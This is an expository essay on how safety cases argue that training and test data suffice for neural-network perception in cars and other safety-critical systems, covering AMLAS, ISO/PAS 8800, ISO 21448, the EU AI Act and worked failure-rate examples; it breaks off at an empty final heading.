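# Arguing That Training and Test Data Are Sufficient for Safety-Critical Neural Networks

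## What it means for data to be sufficient

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Cars use neural networks to find pedestrians and road signs in camera images, and hospitals use them to look for disease in scans. Where a mistake can injure someone, the developer may have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air traffic control among the fields that require one. If the system relies on a neural network, the safety case must also show that the data was good enough, both the examples used to build the network and the further examples used to test it.

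A typical case is a car with a forward-facing camera and a detector, a network that draws boxes around the pedestrians and stop signs in each image. If the detector misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a stop sign that isn't there, the car may brake and be hit from behind.

### Examples in place of a specification

Developers usually build such a detector by supervised learning, in which people label a collection of images and an algorithm fits the network to the labels. The training set is a list of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an image and each y is its label. Some function f, which nobody can write down, assigns the right label to every possible image, and the aim is to find a function h that comes close to f. The network receives each image as a list of numbers, more than six million (1920 × 1080 × 3) for a single frame of high-definition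 video. It combines these numbers through adjustable parameters to produce an output. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to reduce the loss. Developers want the network to generalise, which means performing well on images that were not in the training set, but a network can fit its training examples closely without generalising.

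Conventional safety engineering depends on a written specification. Engineers identify hazards, derive requirements that control them, and refine the requirements until a programmer can turn each one into code. Reviewers can then check each step against the one before. This process is hard to apply to perception. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Rules can only partly define such a category, so examples have to supply the rest. Salay and Czarnecki also estimate that, without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, no longer apply, even when engineers can read and understand the software. The estimate weights each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

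Banks and Ashmore (2019) argued in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* that training data take the place of the missing specification. They compared learned components with aircraft software, where high-level requirements specify what the software must do and low-level requirements specify how the programmer should do it. Nobody writes low-level requirements for a learned component's behaviour, because they are "implicitly provided via the training data".

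A missing case in the data is therefore a missing requirement. If no training image shows a stop sign half hidden by a branch, nobody has specified that the detector must recognise one. Similarly, a wrong label is a wrong requirement, and two nearly identical examples with different labels are contradictory requirements. Banks and Ashmore give the example of a fictional drone whose network must classify whether the drone has landed. A very smooth landing in wet conditions can produce almost the same sensor readings as flight, so the designers may need to add another sensor. If they could not collect data in certain weather, they might restrict the drone's use until they can.

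The analogy has limits. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs and a training set contains only a finite sample of them. Banks and Ashmore acknowledge that the network's behaviour on other inputs also depends on its structure and the learning algorithm. A network will therefore not necessarily fail on a case missing from its training data. The detector may well recognise the half-hidden sign, since networks are trained to generalise. But the training data give no particular reason to expect that it will, and an assessor has nothing to check the behaviour against.

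There is also no formal way to settle whether the implicit specification is complete. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) says that perception must correctly detect all and only the elements that affect control decisions, and notes that neither this requirement nor its embodiment in data is mathematically precise. This imprecision is part of the appeal of machine learning, but it becomes a problem with rare events such as accidents. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that developers still need concrete requirements for such events to build and test against. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed people who work on driving automation and found that practitioners struggle to specify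 requirements in advance, including requirements on data and annotations. Practitioners often fall back on scenarios and on a description of the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

### Operating conditions, datasets and four properties

That description is called the operational design domain (ODD). It states the conditions, such as roads, weather, light, speed and traffic, in which a system is designed to work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a full safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small. It covers single-lane rural asphalt roads with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

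An ODD lists what can occur, and the operational profile adds how often each kind of input occurs in real use. Two towns can fall within the same ODD, which allows heavy rain, and still have quite different profiles because one gets ten times as much rain as the other.

The ODD also determines which omissions count as gaps in the data, sometimes by accident. SMIRK's developers deliberately excluded people sitting or lying on the road. They took the other pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue of figures, in which every child is a boy and every road worker is a man, so data that cover the whole catalogue still contain no girls.

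Developers divide their data into three sets. They use the development data to build the model and the internal test data to compare candidate models, and they do not see the verification data until the final check. "Test data" covers both the internal test data and the verification data. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) works through the example of a road sign detector, with a dataset of about 52,000 images in 43 classes. The developers keep back a fifth of the images in each class for internal testing, and people outside the development team create the verification set. The verification data are hidden because, as Hawkins and colleagues warn, developers who see a particular failure can train the network to avoid that one example without fixing the wider weakness.

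Four properties organise most arguments about whether such datasets are good enough.

- Relevance is the degree to which the data match the environment and sensors of the deployed system. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, give the example of a dataset with only German road signs, which would not be relevant for a car on British roads.
- Completeness is the degree to which the data cover the conditions of the ODD and their combinations. Hawkins lists six features for the road-sign detector, among them rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels. That makes 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes, which is more than the number of images in the collection, although some of the combinations could never occur.
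- Balance is whether each class and condition has enough samples for the purpose of the dataset. Ashmore and colleagues separate it from completeness by its point of view: balance concerns the dataset taken by itself, and completeness concerns the dataset in relation to the world outside it.
- Accuracy is the degree to which labels and recorded values match the truth. In SMIRK, the box around a pedestrian must contain the whole person and may exceed the smallest such box by no more than 10% in any dimension.

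### Building a safe model and showing that it is safe

Calling the data "sufficient" makes two claims. The first is that the development data are enough to train a model that meets its safety requirements. The second is that the test data can show whether the model meets them.

Hawkins and colleagues write that the data used to build a model cannot guarantee safety on its own, but must be good enough to make a safe model possible. A badly chosen network or training procedure can produce an unsafe model even from excellent data, so the evidence that a particular model is safe has to come largely from tests.

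The same collection of images can support the building claim but not the testing claim. For example, Hawkins's use case requires an equal number of samples for each road sign, and the developers discard surplus images of speed-limit signs to get closer to that balance. This helps the network learn the rare signs. But real roads have far more speed-limit signs than wildlife warnings, so if the developers drew their test set from the same balanced mix, the overall error rate would be an estimate for roads where every sign is equally common.

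Test data can also be insufficient because there is too little of it. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) tested a detector that uses laser-scanner data on frames (single snapshots from the sensor) in which a car was ahead. It missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. The upper bounds on these miss rates, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence, were 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11.0% for crowded ones. Although the detector did slightly better in the crowded scenes, 67 frames were too few to rule out a higher miss rate there, so the developers would still have to assume that it was worse.

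Researchers differ somewhat on what test data should look like. Paterson and colleagues hold that verification data must be relevant and accurate but need not be balanced or complete, and that it should over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Such a test set is good at exposing weaknesses, but the detector's error rate on it does not estimate how often the detector will fail on the road. Salay and colleagues need that estimate, so their method assumes that test frames are drawn from the distribution the vehicle meets in operation. The two approaches are compatible if developers report results separately for each condition and then weight them by the operational profile, as Salay and colleagues do for crowded scenes.

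### Failures per image, per encounter and per mile

Safety targets and test results often come in different units. A probability per image is the chance that the detector misses a pedestrian or sign in one frame. A probability per encounter is the chance that the system fails to respond to one pedestrian or sign over all the frames in which it is visible. A rate per mile or per hour is how often such failures happen as the vehicle drives. The last two have a simple relation:

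failures per mile = encounters per mile × probability of failure per encounter

Inferring performance per encounter from performance per image is harder, because it depends on how the rest of the system uses the detections and on whether missed detections tend to occur together.

Hawkins's use case works down through these units, starting with the number of missed stop signs that is tolerable in 1,000 miles of driving. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car is likely to meet in that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera captures many frames of each sign, the engineers then work out how many detections the decision software needs, and how far from the sign it needs them, for the car to stop comfortably. The resulting requirement is that the detector find the sign in 95% of frames in which one stands within 80 metres. A detector that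 misses 5% of these frames can still miss far fewer than 5% of signs.

Salay and colleagues work up from the miss rate per frame to the risk per encounter for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software loses the vehicle after nine consecutive missed frames, and a further five frames without braking can make a collision unavoidable. At ten frames a second, a hazardous interruption therefore takes at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames. If each frame independently has a 6.7% chance of a miss, the binomial distribution gives a probability of about 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for 14 or more misses in 55 frames. For crowded scenes, where the bound on the miss rate is 11.0%, the probability is 2.06 × 10⁻³. Weighting these results by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a bound of just under 1 in 10,000 per encounter. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from crowded scenes, which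 the test data covered thinly.

The bound on collisions looks less alarming per frame than per hour. Salay and colleagues assume one such encounter every 500 metres and express the bound as 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame of driving. At the vehicle's top speed of 40 km/h, there are 80 encounters an hour, and the same bound is about 0.008 collisions per hour, or one every 125 hours. The bound is cautious because it assumes a stopped car at every junction and a crash after every hazardous sequence of misses.

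The assumption of independence affects the result more than any of the numbers do. Salay and colleagues accept it for typical cars but reject it for unusual ones, which the detector is likely to miss in every frame if it misses them in one. If a miss in one frame always meant a miss in every frame, the probability per encounter would equal the probability per frame, 6.7%, which is nearly six thousand times the figure that independence gives. Similarly, more frames of the same pedestrian would add very little protection if the person's clothing or posture were unlike anything in the training data.

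SMIRK's requirements address the problem by limiting misses over short sequences as well as in single images. The detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may also miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one image. The sequence requirement is stricter, because a detector that missed pedestrians in 7% of images at random would miss them in two or more images in about 4% of sequences, four times the 1% allowed.

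## From a safety requirement to a data requirement

Whether data are sufficient depends on what they are for. A safety case specifies this through a chain of requirements that starts from a hazard, such as a car driving past a stop sign, and ends with checkable statements about images and labels. AMLAS, an assurance method by Hawkins and colleagues, includes a template for the data part of this chain.

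### The claims and the evidence under them

The template is a tree of claims, each supported by either narrower claims or evidence. The top claim, G3.1, is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient, and it covers all three datasets. Two claims support it. G3.2 is that the data requirements are the right ones, meaning that data meeting them would make it possible to train a model that satisfies its safety requirements. G3.3 is that the data meet the data requirements.

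The evidence for G3.2 is a justification report, in which developers explain why they believe their list of data requirements is good enough. Hawkins and colleagues expect the report to draw on expert review and statistical analysis. The evidence for G3.3 is a set of validation results for each dataset. Paterson and colleagues divide G3.3 into four narrower claims about relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and developers must justify that choice of claims. Many datasets could meet the same requirements, so developers also keep a log of how and why they collected, processed and supplemented the data. If the data fall short of a requirement, developers must justify the shortfall. For example, a young child crossing in front of a fast car matters for safety, but collecting images of this is impractical.

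G3.2 can fail while G3.3 holds. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6% of the training data came from male patients. If the developers of such a model had no requirement about patients' sex, the data could still meet every requirement they had set.

### From missed stop signs to a detection score

Hawkins wrote his road-sign use case for BSI, the British standards body, and it follows the whole chain for one detector. The first safety requirement, SR1, is the 95% detection rate per frame for stop signs within 80 metres. SR2 limits false detections. In Paterson and colleagues' version, the chance of reporting a stop sign where there is none must be below 1% in each frame. SR3 requires the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

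SR2 is weaker than it looks because, at ten frames a second, a 1% chance of a false detection per frame would produce one every ten seconds on average. The requirement is therefore safe only if the decision software ignores isolated detections. Hawkins's wording is also ambiguous. Where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which could be misread as allowing false detections in 98% of frames.

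These requirements describe roads and distances, but developers need scores they can compute from images, so the engineers translate them into two machine learning requirements. MLR1 is that the detector's mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. The detector gives each report a confidence score, and lowering the threshold for reporting a sign raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the average of this area, usually over classes. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box closely enough. Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. MLR2 is that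 the detector must keep the same score across the stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

Meeting MLR1 does not guarantee meeting SR1. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs with no false alarms and never finds the other 10%. Its average precision is 0.90, so it meets MLR1, but it fails SR1, which requires 95%.

Position raises a similar problem. Hawkins accepts that developers must justify the 0.90 threshold against all three safety requirements. For SR3, he proposes that they calculate distances from the images and show that any overlap poor enough to violate MLR1 also violates the distance limit. But the safety argument needs the converse, that any violation of the distance limit also violates MLR1. By a rough calculation, a sign 75 centimetres wide, seen from 80 metres through a lens with a 65-degree field of view, is about 14 pixels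 wide in a high-definition frame. A box one pixel too wide and one pixel too tall still has an overlap of about 0.87, which most scoring rules would accept. If the car judged distance from the size of the box, it would place the sign about five metres too close.

### Five data requirements and their evidence

Data requirements DR1 to DR5 are meant to encode MLR1 and MLR2. The roughly 52,000 images came from German roads, but the car was to drive in the United Kingdom.

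| Data requirement | Evidence that the data meet it |
|---|---|
| DR1 (relevance): images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's own camera | The camera that took the images is a different one, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical |
| DR2 (relevance): every sign in the images is a sign found on UK roads | Developers checked for signs that do not apply in the UK and removed those images |
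| DR3 (accuracy): each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | Staff had training before they labelled anything, and the developers checked a random sample of boxes |
| DR4 (balance): there is an equal number of samples of each sign in the UK's 2016 traffic sign regulations | Developers merged the rare wildlife signs into one class and used fewer of the speed-limit signs |
| DR5 (completeness): there are samples of each viable combination of the six features in MLR2 | Developers found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones |

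A reviewer would probably first question the word "comparable" in the evidence for DR1, because two cameras with the same resolution can differ in colour, lens distortion and performance in low light. Hawkins adds in a note that the images should also reflect where the camera is mounted on the vehicle, which the evidence does not cover. Since "sufficiently representative" has no threshold, the reviewer cannot tell whether the evidence is enough. The developers could provide better evidence by filming the same scenes with both cameras and comparing the detector's miss rates.

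The evidence for DR2 has a different weakness. Removing German signs eliminates irrelevant images but does not supply missing British ones, and a dataset of only stop signs would satisfy DR2. DR4 should close this gap because it covers every sign in the UK regulations. However, the German collection has only 43 classes and the regulations define far more signs, so merging and discarding could not meet DR4 as written.

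Merging the wildlife signs balanced the classes by redefining them. This does no harm if the car should respond the same way to every wildlife sign, and the developers could settle the matter by stating this in the hazard analysis. But if the car should slow down more for deer than for toads, the developers have changed the requirement to suit the data. The merged class could also consist almost entirely of signs for one animal, which a count of samples per class would not reveal.

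DR3 sets no upper limit on the size of a box, so a box around the entire image would comply. SMIRK's 10% limit on oversized boxes avoids this. The random check of labels also needs a sample size and a tolerable error rate before a reviewer can judge it.

DR5 is about combinations of features, but the developers found a shortage in a single feature, heavy rain. A dataset can contain many images of heavy rain and many of darkness without any of heavy rain in the dark. DR5 also sets no minimum number of samples for each combination.

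The developers used simple mathematical models to add fog to images and generative AI to add rain and glare, then inspected a random sample of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. Hawkins and colleagues set a higher standard for simulated data, requiring developers to identify the gaps between the simulation and reality and demonstrate that these are not material to building a safe system. Visual inspection cannot fully demonstrate this, because a network may rely on patterns in generated rain that people do not notice. The verification set in the use case also contains artificially altered images. If the same generator produced the rain in both sets, good results in synthetic rain would be weak evidence of how the network performs in real rain.

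Hawkins presents the use case as an illustration of a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times. A second pass could fix most of these gaps.

### The dataset lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

The use case applies ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which can be issued before a full international standard exists. The introduction says that detailed requirements on the process or the product aren't possible because AI has too many applications and is changing too quickly. Manufacturers must instead build an assurance argument for each project, so the clause on data tells them what work to do but lets them set the numbers.

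As Hawkins summarises the clause, a manufacturer must define a lifecycle for its datasets that covers gathering, creation, safety analysis, verification, validation, management and maintenance. The lifecycle must allow the manufacturer to revise a dataset when the safety requirements change or when the deployed system reveals a weakness in the data. The manufacturer must also be able to trace the links between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements.

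Dataset safety analysis is the most useful of these activities for G3.2. Engineers look for ways a dataset could be deficient, find the root cause of each deficiency, and ask whether it could lead the system to violate a safety requirement. They then write dataset requirements that prevent the deficiency or reduce its effects. In the stop-sign example, labellers might skip signs half hidden by branches. The detector could then learn to treat such signs as background and violate SR1, so the developers would need a rule for labelling partly hidden signs and an audit to check that they were labelled. This analysis gives engineers a source of data requirements besides the list of operating conditions. They can also start from triggering conditions, the circumstances that cause hazardous behaviour in a system with no broken parts.

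*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes four established techniques for the analysis. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the dataset, which might lead engineers to notice that it has no pedestrians at night. Fault tree analysis works backwards from a hazard to its possible causes, such as a lack of pedestrian examples. Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from a fault, such as a labelling error, to its effect on the system. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system, including the process that trains the model. Even used together, the four techniques can miss a deficiency that nobody thought of, and each has its own weakness. HAZOP relies on expert judgement, fault tree analysis requires the hazard to have been identified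 already, failure mode analysis can miss interactions between faults, and STPA generates so many scenarios that engineers struggle to rank them.

ISO/PAS 8800 also has a longer list of properties than AMLAS. Abbaspour and colleagues give nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Several of the additions concern how data are handled more than what they contain. Integrity, for example, is about preventing corruption and processing errors, and temporality is about whether data are out of date.

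### Dataset requirements with test cases

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm also show how to test a dataset requirement much as programmers test software. One of their examples requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully annotated. They choose test cases from each kind of dataset that should pass and each kind that should fail. A dataset of 11,000 annotated images passes, and one of 9,000 fails. A dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated also fails, and the developers learn that 1,500 images missed labelling.

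Another example is occlusion, the proportion of a pedestrian that other objects hide. The dataset must include annotated pedestrians with no more than 70% occlusion, so the test cases are close to that limit. A value of 70.0% passes and 70.1% fails, but 70.0% also fails if the annotator measured it incorrectly.

A computer can check most of these requirements, which is an advantage over a phrase like "sufficiently representative", but they have little connection to safety. For example, ten thousand annotated images of an empty street at noon would meet the first requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues write that reviewers should make sure 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but they offer no calculation for this figure or for the 2,200 frames they require in a real-world test set.

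Even a dataset in which every pedestrian is fully visible would meet the occlusion requirement. The requirement also excludes pedestrians who are more than 70% hidden, such as a child about to step out from behind a parked car. A completeness requirement would instead set a minimum number of pedestrians at each of several levels of occlusion, and the developers would have to explain in the safety case what protects people hidden beyond the limit.

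Hawkins's requirements have the opposite fault. Developers can trace DR1 and DR5 to a hazard, but an assessor cannot easily tell whether the data meet them. A requirement that is both traceable and easy to check might specify a minimum number of real images of stop signs in heavy rain after dark, and include a calculation that derives that number from the miss rate SR1 allows.

Developers who reuse public driving datasets have to do more of this work themselves. Abbaspour and colleagues examined the published descriptions of KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset for evidence of the nine properties. They found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability in all three, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. For nuScenes and Waymo, they found no evidence of independence, which concerns overlap between training and test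 data. They assessed only the documentation, so the data may be better than these findings suggest, but a safety case needs the documentation.

### European rules for data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) sets a general legal requirement on data quality. The training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties and be examined for biases that could affect health and safety. These criteria are close to the four properties in AMLAS. They include no thresholds, and the phrase "to the best extent possible" means that accuracy and completeness are judged by effort as well as outcome.

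The Act and AMLAS divide data differently. In the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "validation data" are used to tune a model, so they count as development data under AMLAS. "Testing data" are used to evaluate a system independently before it goes on the market, so they are closest to AMLAS's verification data.

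Article 10 binds the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop such a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. It does not directly bind most carmakers. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions, not including Article 10, apply to products covered by the laws in Section B of the Act's first annex, such as those on motor vehicles and civil aviation. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules under those laws. Medical devices are in Section A of the annex in the 2024 Act, so Article 10 applies directly to the high-risk ones, although the Commission may limit this where the existing device rules protect people at least as well.

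These obligations are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, which covers quality management. Device makers therefore have no harmonised standard that explains how complete their data must be.

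The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance for applicants, not law, and covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. It asks applicants to define data quality requirements for each application, covering completeness, representativeness, accuracy, annotation, traceability from the data's origin, protection against corruption, and independence between the training, validation and test sets. This list is closer to the nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800 than to Article 10. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal rules for trustworthy AI.

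### When the data pass and the model fails

Even if the developers fix every weakness in DR1 to DR5 and the reviewer accepts all of their evidence, the detector may still not meet SR1. In the use case, for example, DR5 called for samples at every level of fog, and the developers used artificial fog to help provide them. Yet in an illustrative test, the selected model kept its score of 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5 and fell below the requirement in thicker haze. Whether this is acceptable depends on how that artificial haze compares with the worst fog in the ODD.

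AMLAS allows for this, since G3.2 claims only that an adequate model is possible and leaves the rest to verification. ISO/PAS 8800 also requires verification of the AI system against its safety requirements. If the system meets them in only part of its input space, the developers must report this to the team responsible for the wider vehicle system. That team can add other protections or restrict the system's use. Hawkins gives the example of allowing operation only up to a certain level of fog.

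This answer is sound, but G3.2 remains hard to test. If a model meets its requirements, the data were evidently good enough to build it, but if it does not, the network or the training procedure may be at fault, so the failure does not prove that the data requirements were wrong. Before training, developers can rely on little except expert judgement, statistical analysis and experience with similar systems. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and list how to justify data criteria from a safety perspective as an open question.

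G3.2 also does not address whether the verification data can expose a bad model, even though G3.1 covers all three datasets. Paterson and colleagues address this at the verification stage with a separate claim that the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of each safety requirement in the operating context. A safety case that stopped at the data stage would have no argument for that claim. G3.3 requires all three datasets to meet the data requirements, but verification data do not need to be balanced, so each requirement should state which datasets it applies to.

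Tests have to settle whether a model is safe, but developers should also argue that their training data are sufficient, partly because tests cover only some of the situations that the car will meet. If the detector passes a test on a hundred half-hidden signs, a reviewer has more reason to expect it to recognise others when the training data contained many such signs in varied surroundings. The data requirements also help when a model fails. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, internal tests reveal that a model makes more errors in bright sunlight. The developers might then collect more images taken in bright sunlight, and if their data requirements did not mention that condition, they would need to correct the requirements as well as the dataset.

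## Using triggering conditions to decide what data to collect

The road-sign use case listed six features, such as rain and glare, but the list does not show which combinations need hundreds of images and which need only a few. Developers can decide by asking how the system could injure someone when nothing has broken, which conditions would cause that, and what data would prevent or reveal it.

### Harm without a fault

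This approach comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF. It covers harm from a system that has no fault, whereas ISO 26262 covers faults such as a dead sensor or a bug in the code. ISO 21448 attributes this harm to a functional insufficiency, a weakness either in what the designers specified or in how well a component performs. For example, a network that overlooks half-hidden stop signs has a functional insufficiency even if its code is correct. A second edition of the standard reached the working draft stage in July 2026.

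An insufficiency does no harm until something in the traffic scene exposes it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. On a straight road the system works as intended. On a bend with a slower vehicle ahead, the radar detects that vehicle late. The slower vehicle on the bend is the triggering condition, and the chain runs as follows:

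triggering condition → functional insufficiency → hazardous behaviour → hazard → harm

The hazardous behaviour here is the car braking too late. Whether this becomes a hazard, and whether anyone is hurt, depends on the surrounding traffic. Including the triggering condition in the development data may remove the insufficiency, and including it in the test data can show whether the insufficiency remains.

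ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers use analysis and exploratory driving to identify previously unknown scenarios. Better data, a design change or a restriction on use can then move a scenario from area 2 (known and hazardous) to area 1 (known and not hazardous). According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), the standard requires separate evidence for areas 2 and 3. Developers test known hazardous scenarios directly, but for the unknown ones in area 3 they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, for example using evidence from long-term fleet tests.

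Engineers can set aside a behaviour if it causes no harm or if people can generally control the resulting hazard. They cannot set aside needless braking, because the driver behind may be unable to stop. Developers therefore need data on conditions that cause false detections as well as conditions that hide pedestrians.

### Where candidate conditions come from

Guide-word analysis is the most systematic source of triggering conditions. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied the HAZOP technique to computer vision by following light from its source, through the air and off objects, into the lens, the sensor electronics and the algorithm. They described these stages with 52 parameters and combined each with 17 guide words, such as "more", "less" and "where else". Nine experts spent a year asking what each of the 884 combinations could mean and what might go wrong as a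 result. They produced 947 entries because some combinations had several meanings.

Some entries in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* are obvious, such as a light source that is brighter than expected and overexposes whatever it lights. A less obvious entry is more light sources than expected leaving too few shadows, which can cause errors in an algorithm that relies on them.

STPA starts from control actions instead. Engineers take an action such as braking, suppose that the car fails to brake with a pedestrian ahead, and look for interactions that could explain the failure. For example, the camera's automatic exposure control might darken the image without sending the braking software a warning that the image has become less reliable.

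A third list comes from sensor physics. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, start from thirty known factors that degrade a car camera, including lens scratches, ageing electronics and windscreen distortion. They discard those that only affect the frame rate or drop frames, and their table lists 22. They give each factor a few states, such as "normal", "low" and "high", so that developers can write requirements for particular states. This is a position paper, and they did not test a model.

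Accident reports and records of test drives are a fourth source of triggering conditions. Developers can also search recorded data for failures that their existing list does not explain. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023) built a probability model of how known conditions affect a laser scanner. A statistical test picks out scenes that the model explains poorly, and experts examine them and propose a cause. If adding the proposed condition makes the model fit, they have a new candidate for the list.

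### Low sun behind a pedestrian on a wet road

Suppose a car with a forward camera drives towards a low sun after rain, and a pedestrian steps into the road. Three CV-HAZOP entries apply. "More" light intensity gives overexposure, "as well as" applied to reflectance gives glare from a surface that is partly shiny and partly dull, and "less" exposure time gives dark areas without detail. On flat, smooth water, the sun's reflection appears as far below the horizon as the sun is above it. For a camera 1.3 metres above the road, the feet of a pedestrian 30 metres away are about 2.5 degrees below the horizon. When the sun is 2.5 degrees up, its reflection falls around the pedestrian's feet, and a rough road smears it into a long streak. The camera shortens its exposure to compensate for the brightness, and the pedestrian appears as a dark shape with no visible legs.

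The engineers next link the condition to an insufficiency. The camera may have too little dynamic range to record the pedestrian, in which case more images will not help and the car needs a better camera or another sensor. If a person can still find the pedestrian in the image, the weakness is probably in the network, which may have learned to rely on legs, clothing or skin. The engineers would then collect more training data.

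The third step is to estimate exposure, which is how often the condition occurs in operation. The engineers can calculate where the sun was in any recorded frame from the vehicle's position, heading and clock, and use weather records for a first guess at whether the road was wet. They should measure exposure as a share of pedestrian encounters rather than driving time, because in winter the sun is low when many people are walking to work or school. Suppose they find the condition in 1 of every 500 encounters.

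Engineers can calculate a pass mark for a triggering condition from its exposure and the safety target. In an invented example, the detector may fail in at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrian encounters overall, and the engineers allow low sun to account for a fifth of those failures, or 1 in 50,000 encounters. Dividing by the exposure of 1 in 500 gives a permissible failure rate of 1 in 100 when low sun is present. A detector that failed every time in low sun would add 1 failure in 500 encounters, twenty times the overall limit, but its average success rate over all encounters would still be above 99%. Low sun therefore needs its own test slice, a subset of the test data that developers score separately.

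If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the probability of 299 independent encounters without a failure would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The slice therefore needs at least 299 encounters for 95% confidence. To allow for one failure, the developers must plan for 473 from the start. The resulting requirement could read:

- Condition: the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon and within 15 degrees of the pedestrian's bearing from the camera, and the road between them is wet.
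- Development data: at least 1,000 real encounters in this condition, with adults and children, from at least 50 sites.
- Verification data: at least 299 further encounters, each from a different site and day, recorded with the production camera.
- Comparison data: similar pedestrians at the same sites with a wet road and high sun, a dry road and low sun, and a dry road and high sun.
- Pass mark: in all 299 verification encounters, the detector finds the pedestrian in enough frames, and early enough, for the car to stop.

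The comparison data show whether low sun and a wet road degrade performance. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) treats a condition as only a potential triggering condition until tests show that it makes performance worse than in nominal conditions. With four combinations of sun and road, the developers can also tell whether the wet road adds to the effect of the sun. If it does not, they can drop the wet road from the definition and find examples far more easily.

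The figure of 1,000 development encounters has a weaker basis than the 299, because a failure budget does not determine how many examples a network needs to learn. The developers could train on 250, 500 and 1,000 encounters and see whether the miss rate on their internal test data is still falling.

The developers would have to record about 150,000 pedestrian encounters to get 299 of this kind by chance, so they would need to seek them out or stage them. This makes the condition far more common in the data than on the road, so they must weight the slice's result by the exposure estimate when they combine it with results from other slices. If the detector fails, they can collect more data, add a sensor, or have the car slow down when it faces a low sun.

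### How many candidates degrade the model

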